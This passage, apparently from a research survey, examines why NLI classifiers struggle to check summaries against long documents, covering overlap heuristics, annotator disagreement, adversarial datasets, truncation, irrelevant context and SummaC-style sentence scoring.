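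Training on MultiNLI rewards a classifier for using all three heuristics. In the training set, the overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Even the exceptions do little to discourage the overlap heuristic, because in 133 of the 261 the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a classifier can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

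HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the pairs and wrongly predicts entailment for the other half. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI, where it reached 84%. On HANS, they counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". Guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
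|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The three older models in the study did no better overall. ESIM, for instance, scored 2% or less where the heuristic was wrong. BERT got every simple swap of subject and object wrong, such as labeling "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge". Yet other research had found that BERT represents grammatical subjects well. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the errors mostly to MultiNLI, which had too few examples that would teach BERT to use this grammatical information.

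Online workers found the test difficult, averaging 76%, which could support the objection that its odd sentences make it unfair. But three linguists averaged 97%, and the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they weren't simply accepting any hypothesis that shared the premise's words.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, increasing it by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing ones well but scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis. The added data had included only passive premises that don't entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to reject all passives.

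They also tested the retrained BERT on another group's sentence pairs, which compare, say, how nasty a cat and a dog are. Where the hypothesis reversed the comparison, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. HANS sentences are mostly short, and BERT apparently applied little of what it learned from them to longer sentences.

The bias also appears in models trained on graphs of each sentence's meaning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that these models favoured entailment on HANS even more than text models do. The graphs for "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their parts, so a model can still rely on the overlap.

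A classifier that relies on the overlap heuristic accepts a summary that mixes up who paid whom, because the words still match the source. It may also give a faithful summary a lower score just because the summary uses different words from the source.

### One gold label, several readings

Training on a single gold label per pair also teaches a classifier to be confident about pairs on which readers disagree. With five annotators, a 3–2 split could come from carelessness or from two sensible readings of the same sentence. More annotators can help distinguish these cases.

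Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. If disagreement is only noise, the judgements on a pair should cluster around one value. To test this, they held back ten judgements for each pair, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten.

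Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. The extra clusters generally predicted the held-back judgements at least as well as a single cluster did. Some of these splits reflect disagreement about what a word means, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful.

A smaller experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gives no sign that human labels get more consistent as the premise gets longer. People judged the same comparison as two single words, as two sentences, or as a paragraph and a sentence, and the variance of their judgements rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue might explain part of the rise, and the researchers call the experiment exploratory. But their measure of separate clusters in the judgements, which random carelessness shouldn't raise, also doubled between words and sentences, though it barely changed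 between sentences and paragraphs.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the three labels but collected 100 votes per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI development pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the original gold label in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These were the most doubtful pairs, and the changed labels amount to 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one.

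The extra votes can correct a poor label, but they can't settle a pair that divides readers, as two SNLI examples show. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The old label was entailment, but 93 of 100 people chose neutral, so the old label came from an unrepresentative sample of opinion. In the other, a person is gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". For this pair, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Its gold label is in effect arbitrary, and a classifier trained on it learns to treat the answer given by half of the readers as correct.

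Nie, Zhou and Bansal found that models' accuracy dropped from about 90% on the pairs people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. They also measured the distance between a model's three probabilities and the shares of people choosing each label, with zero meaning a perfect match. A second group of 100 people came within 0.06 of the first group on SNLI and 0.07 on MultiNLI. The best model's distance was 0.22 on SNLI. On MultiNLI every model scored 0.31 or 0.32, slightly worse than assigning each label a probability of one third. An entailment score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of readers would accept the claim.

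Some minority labels are mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated mistakes from real differences by asking annotators to judge their own earlier reasoning. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they received everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and marked whether each made sense. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts any explanation given for it.

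In one of their examples, the premise is that newspaper preprints (advertising inserts) cost perhaps as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Annotators variously labeled the pair entailment, neutral and contradiction. On a second look, those who had chosen entailment and contradiction rejected their own explanations as mistakes. That left only neutral, since the premise gives a lowest price but no highest.

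Annotators found their own errors in 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). The researchers had picked these pairs for disagreement, so the rate would be lower for MultiNLI as a whole. After they removed the rejected labels, the average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of the disagreement was real. GPT-4, the best automatic error detector they tried, did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) has since examined whether language models can write and check the explanations themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used the VariErr data to estimate each pair's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

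*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted such explanations by type. It reports 90% and 88% agreement in two datasets when the explanation was that the premise doesn't mention something. This is somewhat encouraging for checking summaries, because a checker needs that reasoning to catch an invented detail. Agreement was lowest, at 67% and 70%, for the few explanations that relied on factual knowledge.

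Developers could train on the spread of votes instead of the majority. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), models trained on data that preserves disagreement better reflect the range of human readings. The same choice arises for reward models trained on people's preferences between outputs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagree on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements are pure error.

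### What the remedies removed

Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting the easy pairs to remove annotation artifacts can create new ones. If one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. Filtering also discards examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers would rather balance the clues across labels.

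*SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, tested how well word overlap alone predicts labels before and after filtering. It labelled pairs with the highest overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the lowest as neutral. This method scored an F1 of 57.0% before filtering and 54.1% after, and dropped to 39.7% only on a subset of hard pairs.

Another approach changes the training instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model, so that the main model learns more from the rest. On SNLI this lowered the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. That is a modest drop, though agreement shouldn't fall to zero, because the hypothesis-only model is often correct.

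Larger pretrained models helped more. The best model of early 2018 scored 72.7% on SNLI's hard pairs. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset called FEVER, scored 84.5% on those pairs, still eight points below its score on the full test set.

Nie, Williams and colleagues built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) by having people look for the remaining weaknesses. A writer received a short passage and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the pair, with a third to break ties. The researchers then added the new data to the training set, trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for a total of three rounds. One hypothesis that fooled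 the model stated that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The passage contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, but the model labeled the pair as entailment.

ANLI has about 163,000 training pairs, including many that were written to fool a model but didn't. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds' test sets. With FEVER and ANLI added to its training data, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. The scores are low partly because the test sets contain only pairs that a similar model had already misclassified.

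The gains on older weaknesses were uneven. Adding ANLI raised RoBERTa's score on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but on SNLI's hard pairs only from 84.5% to 84.7%. Another test appends the words "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which changes their word overlap with the premises but not their meaning. RoBERTa scored about 91% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and 67.9% on these, and adding ANLI did not help (67.4%). A RoBERTa trained on all the data but given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on ANLI's three rounds, within three points of the full model on the last two. Nie, Williams and colleagues think this is because the test pairs are very hard, which may be right, but writers were evidently still leaving clues in the hypotheses.

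The VitaminC dataset, introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), is designed to counter these clues. It uses Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, such as one that raised the Prius family's sales figure from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each edit. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold less than 5 million units and the new one refutes it, while the reverse holds for "more than 5 million". Because the same claim appears with opposite labels, a classifier can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. Word overlap between claim and evidence also helps little, since the two versions of the evidence are nearly identical and annotators avoided copying exact phrases and figures.

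VitaminC takes some 326,000 of its pairs from about 107,000 real edits. To cover facts that rarely change, annotators made another 163,000 pairs by rewriting FEVER's evidence so that its verdict reversed. When the evidence changed, a classifier trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in 56% of cases, compared with 86% for one trained on both datasets. Adding VitaminC also raised accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact-checking tests and by 6% on adversarial NLI.

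The tests from 2025 and 2026 that still find hypothesis clues and overlap bias mostly cover models fine-tuned on NLI data, the kind people usually download as checkers. They don't show whether a large language model that is only given instructions has the same biases. Such a model has had less opportunity to learn the habits of SNLI's writers, unless its pretraining data included the corpus. For fine-tuned checkers, contrastive pairs are the most direct remedy because they make the shortcut useless during training. But each VitaminC example uses only one sentence of evidence, and most ANLI passages are no longer than a paragraph.

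## Why do sentence-pair classifiers fail on long premises?

Documents are many times longer than the premises in SNLI and MultiNLI. Schuster and colleagues measured text lengths in the training sets and several document benchmarks with T5's tokeniser, which gives slightly higher counts than the corpora's own.

| Dataset | Mean premise (tokens) | Range of the middle 80% | Mean hypothesis (tokens) |
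|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17 | 9–27 | 10 |
| MultiNLI | 28 | 9–50 | 13 |
| ANLI | 80 | 53–111 | 13 |
| DocNLI | 530 | 70–1,312 | 99 |
| SummaC | 679 | 240–1,234 | 63 |
| ContractNLI | 2,409 | 939–4,409 | 19 |

The average source document in SummaC is about 25 times as long as the average MultiNLI premise, and the average contract in the legal benchmark ContractNLI is nearly 90 times as long. Nine in ten MultiNLI premises have 50 tokens or fewer, while nine in ten SummaC documents have at least 240. The documents also have many more sentences than MultiNLI premises, with an average of 22 in SummaC and 80 in ContractNLI.

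### Near-chance results on news articles

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it with whole news articles as premises and single sentences from machine-written summaries as hypotheses. The researchers labelled the 503 test pairs themselves because crowd workers agreed too little. BERT's balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Training on the fact-checking dataset FEVER instead gave 52.1%. Training on about a million examples that software had made from news articles, for instance by swapping a name or number in a sentence, gave 74.2%.

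The researchers suggested that the results were poor because news articles differ too much from the texts in MultiNLI and FEVER, and because summarisers make mistakes that people writing hypotheses don't. They didn't attribute the results to length. Their training procedure probably also hurt the results. Their own model had only two labels, so they removed every neutral pair from MultiNLI to make the comparison fair. The classifier therefore learned to tell entailment from contradiction, but its training data had no examples in which an invented detail, like the council's unanimous vote, counted as an error. Many of the articles also exceeded BERT's 512-token limit. With so many possible causes, the 52% figure gives little indication of why the classifier failed.

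### The long-premise conjecture

*Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2021) proposed that length was the main cause. Its "long premise conjecture" is that classifiers trained on short premises do badly at checking summaries and answering questions about a passage because they can't make inferences over longer texts.

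Testing the conjecture required a large NLI dataset with long premises. One was built from RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams whose passages average 271 words and whose questions each have four possible answers. Each passage became a premise, and each question was combined with each of its answers to form a hypothesis. For example, "What building were the four captives inside on Tuesday?" and "CNN headquarters" become "The four captives were inside CNN headquarters on Tuesday." The passage entails the hypothesis made from the correct answer but not the other three.

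A language model did most of the rewriting, but it sometimes dropped information or added unsupported details. Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted a generated sentence only if it was between 80% and 120% as long as the question and answer together. Otherwise they used grammatical rules or joined the question to the answer.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of RoBERTa on MultiNLI, ANLI and the converted RACE, and tested them on the pairs from Kryściński and colleagues. In a second test, each model ranked five machine-written summaries of an article, and the researchers counted how often the top one was factually correct. They ran the MultiNLI and ANLI models on whole articles and on articles split into short segments. For the split articles, they used the highest entailment score from any segment.

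| Training data | Mean premise (words) | Balanced accuracy, whole article | Balanced accuracy, split | Ranking, whole article | Ranking, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | – | 54.8% | – | 50.5% | – |
| MultiNLI | 22 | 51.9% | 69.9% | 49.5% | 66.4% |
| ANLI | 54 | 62.6% | 57.3% | 54.2% | 66.4% |
| RACE | 271 | 86.6% | – | 75.7% | – |

The MultiNLI model did no better on whole articles than a RoBERTa with no NLI training. Splitting the articles into short segments raised its balanced accuracy by 18 points, with the same weights and claims. The model could evidently recognise support for a claim in a short segment but not in a whole article.

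Given whole articles, the MultiNLI model probably rejected nearly every claim, including those the article supported. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was only 0.15. With balanced accuracy near 50%, an F1 that low means the model gave almost every claim the rarer label. That label is presumably "inconsistent", since Kryściński and colleagues put the share of summaries with an inconsistency at up to 30%.

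An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020), includes a ranking test on single sentences. Given one sentence from an article, the MultiNLI model ranked a correct claim above an incorrect one 81.8% of the time, and the RACE model did so 86.6% of the time. The RACE model led by about 5 points on this test, but by 26 points when ranking summaries of whole articles. If training on RACE had simply made RoBERTa better at entailment, the RACE model should have had a clear lead on both. The two models also scored about the same on a set of short logic problems (69.5% for the RACE model and 70.9% for the MultiNLI model).

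The earlier version also plots accuracy against premise length. On the reading-comprehension questions, the MultiNLI model's accuracy fell sharply once passages exceeded 150 words, while the RACE model's fell much less. At about 1.3 tokens per word, 150 words is roughly 200 tokens, well within RoBERTa's input limit, so truncation can't explain why the decline starts there.

However, that plot combines four question sets. Passages average 75 words in CosmosQA and 110 in DREAM, but over 250 in MultiRC and RACE. The longer passages therefore come with different kinds of questions, many of them from RACE itself, on which the RACE model had trained. A second plot avoids this overlap because it covers summary checking, a task on which neither model had trained. Beyond 200 words, the MultiNLI model's accuracy on this task fell much more steeply than the RACE model's.

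### What else could explain the RACE result?

RACE differs from MultiNLI in vocabulary, size, task and genre as well as length. Mishra and colleagues found that similar proportions of each dataset's vocabulary appear in the test questions. They also rewrote some test questions by hand to check whether the RACE model had learned quirks of the automatic rewriting. The model did better on the handwritten versions, by 3 to 22 points depending on the question set, so such quirks probably hadn't helped it.

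The amount of training data doesn't explain the result either. The converted RACE has about 351,000 training pairs, slightly fewer than MultiNLI's 393,000. DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, has only about 18,000, but a model trained on it reached 75.7% balanced accuracy on the news summaries. As the 2020 version reports, models trained on longer premises generally did better at this:

| Training data | Mean premise (words) | Balanced accuracy on news summaries |
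|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 22 | 51.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 | 86.6% |

The pattern isn't perfect. ANLI's premises are shorter than those of CosmosQA, but the ANLI model did better (62.6%).

The experiments can't separate the effect of passage length from that of task type. Exam writers try to make the wrong answers tempting, often by reusing words from the passage. A model trained on such questions may learn not to rely on matching words, which would help it check summaries whatever the length of its training passages. A cleaner test would keep RACE's questions but cut each passage to the sentences needed for the answer. If a model trained on the shortened passages still did well on whole articles, the length of the training passages would not explain its success.

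The type of inference can also matter more than length. Without further training, the MultiNLI model answered 44.3% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. On CosmosQA it answered 38.1% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, even though CosmosQA passages are about a quarter as long. CosmosQA questions require inferring what a passage implies but doesn't state. Havaldar and colleagues found that MultiNLI-trained models have difficulty with this kind of inference even when the premises are short.

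### A classifier that coped until its input limit

Schuster and colleagues found that a T5 model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, FEVER and VitaminC handled long premises much better. They tested it on DocNLI without splitting the documents. To separate the effect of premise length from that of hypothesis length, they looked at the 5,932 test pairs whose hypotheses had at most 20 tokens. F1 stayed high on premises several times longer than those in training, then dropped sharply near the model's input limit, where the software had to cut off the end of the document. They estimated that the drop began at about 400 tokens.

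For short hypotheses with premises over 512 tokens, the model's F1 was only 0.21. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers ran the model on each sentence of the premise separately and used the strongest result.

This seems to conflict with the MultiNLI model's decline at 150 to 200 words, which is roughly 200 to 260 tokens. Differences in training data may explain much of the conflict. Schuster and colleagues included ANLI, whose premises are short paragraphs, and in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, the ANLI model also handled whole articles better than the MultiNLI model. The two studies used different language models, and only Schuster and colleagues restricted the comparison to short hypotheses. F1 is also less reliable for comparing performance across premise lengths, because it depends on the share of entailed pairs, which may vary with length.

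Some classifiers trained on short texts can handle premises of a few hundred tokens. But a classifier trained only on MultiNLI appears to lose accuracy well before the text reaches the model's input limit.

### When the evidence gets cut off

The simplest cause of failure is truncation. A classifier limited to 512 tokens receives only about a fifth of an average ContractNLI document, so it will usually miss a clause on the last page. Truncation should do less harm on news articles, which tend to put the main facts first. Schuster and colleagues cite a finding that, on DocNLI, a model that truncated its input beat one that accepted long documents.

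In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) directly measured the effect of truncation on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as whether it is positive or negative. Laya isn't an NLI classifier, but it works in much the same way, encoding the question, the possible answers and the text together. It uses the long-input encoder from Warner and colleagues, but its default limit is 512 tokens.

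Khan and T took short texts with known answers, mostly 20 to 60 tokens long, and placed them at different points in 1,800-token documents of unrelated filler. When the short text fell beyond Laya's input limit, Laya was right 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57, the same as when the text fit, so accepting only confident answers would not protect a user from errors caused by truncation.

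A short input window can explain why an NLI-based checker misses errors in a long text if the checker takes the whole document at once. The SummaC checkers compare individual sentences, which fit within the window, so if they fail on novels, there must be another reason. Some researchers still treat the input limit as the main problem for NLI-based checkers in general. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on summaries of novel excerpts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long, gives short input windows as the reason such checkers, including SummaC's, often miss errors in long texts.

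### Irrelevant sentences

Even when the whole document fits in the classifier's input, most of it is irrelevant to a given claim. If one sentence of a 22-sentence news story reports that the council approved the bridge, the other 21 may be about traffic, the budget and the weather. SNLI and MultiNLI contain almost no premises with so much irrelevant text.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a controlled test of premise length on MultiNLI classifiers. It added "and true is true" five times to the end of every premise in MultiNLI's development set. The 20 extra words don't change any label, and people who labelled a sample of the padded pairs agreed with the original labels 85% of the time. All six models did worse on the padded pairs. The best model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 48.2%, and the least affected model's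 fell from 73.7% to 63.7%.

Those were older models that compressed each sentence into a single vector, so padding could easily crowd out useful information. BERT and its successors may lose less of it. The padding is also odd text, unlike the irrelevant sentences in an article, which are normal English.

More recent experiments use realistic filler and keep the evidence the same, though they test other kinds of models. Khan and T raised Laya's token limit to 2,048 so nothing was cut off, then varied the amount and type of surrounding text. They tested the released version of Laya and one they had fine-tuned on a mix of short and long documents.

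| Surrounding text | Released version | Version trained on long documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 94% |
| 100 tokens of office notices | 61% | 77% |
| 300 tokens of office notices | 52% | 76% |
| 800 tokens of office notices | 52% | 76% |
| 800 tokens of encyclopedia sentences | 57% | 80% |
| 800 tokens of texts from Laya's other tasks | 42% | 44% |

The first 100 to 300 tokens caused most of the damage. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's score, but the effect levelled off at about 50 tokens. If NLI classifiers behave the same way, a single irrelevant paragraph could cause much of the harm. The length test by Schuster and colleagues might not reveal this, because nine in ten DocNLI premises have at least 70 tokens, and even the shorter premises may include a few irrelevant sentences.

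Training on long documents made Laya much better at ignoring filler made up of office notices, which resembled the filler in its training data. It hardly helped when the filler was text from Laya's other tasks, which looks more like the evidence. The irrelevant sentences in a real article often concern the same people and events as the claim, so they are probably closer to this harder case.

The position of the irrelevant text also mattered. Adding more filler after the key text did no harm when the key text was near the start of the document, but filler before it was much worse. In an 1,800-token document, the released version scored 60.5% when the key text came first and 38.4% when just 100 tokens came before it. Khan and T think the model may be judging the document as a whole instead of searching for the relevant part, though they didn't test this. An NLI classifier that worked this way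 would tend to call a long article neutral towards almost any specific claim, which would fit the MultiNLI model's apparent pattern of rejecting everything.

### Do large language models have the same problem?

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a task much closer to NLI in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. They had five LLMs judge whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. They placed the evidence at 11 positions in text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with total lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The llama text was irrelevant to the claims, so any change in accuracy came from its presence.

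Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, and was higher with the evidence at the beginning or end than in the middle. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% when it received only the claim and the evidence. With the same evidence in the middle of 16,384 tokens, it scored 52%, which is about the same as guessing and lower than the 62% it scored with only the claim. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B also scored 82% without the extra text, and never fell below 76% with the evidence in the middle.

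Length matters more when the surrounding text is misleading. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on question answering, varying the context length and the share of hard distractors.

| Share of hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| 5% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 58.5% | 34.0% |

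In a 128,000-token context, 5% hard distractors is 6,400 tokens, which is longer than the entire shortest context. The bottom two rows therefore reflect both greater length and more misleading text. In the top row, which has no hard distractors, length alone lowers the score by 16.5 points.

The best models of late 2026 lose much less. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long documents with visual content, the best results were 2.3 to 4.8 points lower with every page supplied than with only the pages containing the evidence. Irrelevant material therefore doesn't have to cause a large drop, but these models are far bigger than the encoders that people usually fine-tune on MultiNLI.

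### Evidence in more than one place

Some claims depend on several sentences. An article might name the mayor's sister as Ana Ruiz in its second paragraph and report in its ninth that Ruiz's company won the bridge contract. Together these sentences entail that the mayor's sister's company won the contract, but neither does alone. Classifiers get hardly any training in combining sentences this way from SNLI and MultiNLI, because the premises are single sentences.

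A classifier can do much worse when it can't combine sentences. In the reading-comprehension tests in the 2021 paper by Mishra and colleagues, the MultiNLI model scored 67.8% on DREAM's dialogues when given the whole conversation and 42.3% when the researchers split it up. Guessing would score 33.3%. A reply such as "No, the later one" means little without the question before it. But splitting helped a great deal with news summaries, perhaps because summarisers at the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages, as Kryściński and colleagues observed.

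In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) examined this in longer documents. They took summaries of legal judgments, science-fiction stories and computer science papers, and compared each sentence with the source sentences most similar to it. To estimate how widely the evidence was spread, they calculated each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in the source. A general statement about a whole story resembles many parts of it a little, while a specific detail closely resembles only one or two.

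On the judgments and stories, the checkers generally gave lower scores to more general statements. Scores fell steeply for some checkers and gradually for the two from SummaC, which use NLI classifiers. On the computer science papers, many checkers gave higher scores to more general statements, possibly because several papers stated the same fact and any one of them was enough to support the statement. The study didn't have people check whether each summary sentence was accurate, so some of the low scores may have been correct.

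Mujahid and colleagues also gave the checkers more context by adding the two sentences before and after each source sentence. On the legal judgments, this raised the average score given by AlignScore, a checker trained on NLI and several other tasks, from 0.36 to 0.64. The averages for the two SummaC checkers rose only from 0.36 to 0.39 and from 0.33 to 0.34. If the summaries are mostly accurate, higher scores are better, and the SummaC checkers made little use of the extra sentences. But the experiment can't rule out the possibility that scores rose because a checker became more lenient with longer inputs.

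Pronouns are a common reason that a classifier needs more than one sentence to judge a claim. One article in the study by Kryściński and colleagues reports that the musician B.B. King had been in hospital. Later in the article, publicist Angela Moore says that "he was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren." To accept the claim that King was back home, a classifier has to link "he" to King, which it can't do if it receives only the sentence quoting Moore.

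It is unclear how often classifiers make errors because a sentence depends on its context. Kryściński and colleagues argue from examples that comparing single sentences isn't enough, while Schuster and colleagues found that most sentences in their documents were sufficiently self-contained. One could test this directly by replacing the pronouns in a set of documents with names and measuring how much a classifier's accuracy improves.

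### Words that match by chance

A summariser turned the sentence about B.B. King into "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren." Every word of this false claim appears in the original sentence. A classifier that relies on the overlap heuristics McCoy and colleagues describe would accept it.

Longer documents make such matches more likely. Suppose the story about the bridge also mentions that the school budget passed unanimously. The invented claim that the council approved the bridge unanimously would then consist almost entirely of words from the article. When Naik and colleagues examined 100 errors that a MultiNLI classifier made on ordinary pairs, they attributed 29 to word overlap and only 3 to an unusually long premise. But very long premises are rare in MultiNLI, so premise length would presumably account for more of the errors on documents.

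Chance word overlap doesn't seem to have been the main problem when the MultiNLI model of Mishra and colleagues received whole articles. Such overlap should lead a classifier to accept too many claims, but the model seems to have rejected almost all of them. Naik and colleagues also found errors caused by too little overlap, where the classifier labeled an entailed pair neutral because the two texts shared very few words. Long articles might cause the same error, since few of their words appear in any one claim. Chance overlap may be a bigger danger when a checker splits the article and keeps the highest score, because a single misleading sentence can then get a false claim accepted.

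### Several claims at once

Hypotheses get longer too. They average 13 tokens in MultiNLI and 63 in SummaC, where a typical summary makes several claims. All of them must be supported, so small error rates add up. Suppose a consistent summary makes five claims, and a classifier judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

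It would therefore reject about 23% of consistent summaries. With ten claims, it would reject about 40%.

Inconsistent summaries are easier to classify, because rejecting any one claim is enough. If one of the five claims is false, the classifier accepts the summary only if it misses the false claim and correctly accepts the other four, which has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.041$. It therefore rejects about 96% of these summaries, though sometimes only because it wrongly rejects a true claim. Since it accepts 77% of consistent summaries, its balanced accuracy is about 87%, compared with 95% on individual claims.

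A classifier's errors on different claims aren't independent. If truncation removes the paragraph that supports three of the claims, the classifier will probably get all three wrong. A classifier that takes the whole summary as one hypothesis produces a single score for all the claims instead of judging each one separately.

Schuster and colleagues found that hypothesis length strongly affected their classifier's F1 on DocNLI, and they cite a similar finding for models trained on DocNLI itself. They think longer hypotheses are more ambiguous because they are more likely to contain several questionable claims. Long hypotheses may therefore cause some of the errors that seem to come from long premises. For example, when the ranking tests by Mishra and colleagues replaced single-sentence premises with whole articles, the hypotheses also changed from single claims to whole summaries.

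### An unfamiliar genre

A classifier trained on captions, travel guides and telephone calls may misjudge contracts because legal writing uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, as when "consideration" means payment. Contracts are also long, so a poor result on them could come from either the genre or the length.

ContractNLI lets us separate the two because its annotators marked the sentences that support or contradict each hypothesis. Schuster and colleagues tested their classifiers on those sentences alone and then on whole contracts. In the whole contracts, the classifiers judged each sentence separately, so truncation didn't affect the results. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction.

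| Training data | Marked sentences only | Whole contract |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MultiNLI | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Five general datasets | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Five general datasets and ContractNLI | 0.90 | 0.64 |

When classifiers were given only the marked sentences, training on contracts raised the score from 0.78 to 0.90, which gives a rough idea of how much the unfamiliar genre lowers it. The general classifier's score fell much more, by 0.37, when it was given the whole contract. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the first leaves out all neutral pairs, which makes it an easier test. But the score for always choosing the most common label falls by only 0.19 between the columns, about half as much as the general classifier's.

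The classifier trained only on MultiNLI had an F1 of 0.88 for entailment when it received the marked sentences, although it had seen no contracts in its NLI training. Its F1 fell to 0.55 when it received the whole contract.

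## Can a long document be judged one sentence at a time?

Splitting a document into sentences gives a sentence-pair classifier premises about as long as those in its training data. It also produces dozens of scores for every claim, which a rule must then combine into one verdict. Choosing that rule is hard because a true claim may need only one supporting sentence, but any of the other sentences can get a high score by mistake.

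### A score for every pair of sentences

*SummaC* illustrates its method with a document of four sentences and a summary of three. Nothing in the document supports the summary's last sentence, yet an NLI model that received both texts whole gave an entailment score of 0.91. SummaC instead runs the model on every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence. The twelve entailment scores form a matrix:

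| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

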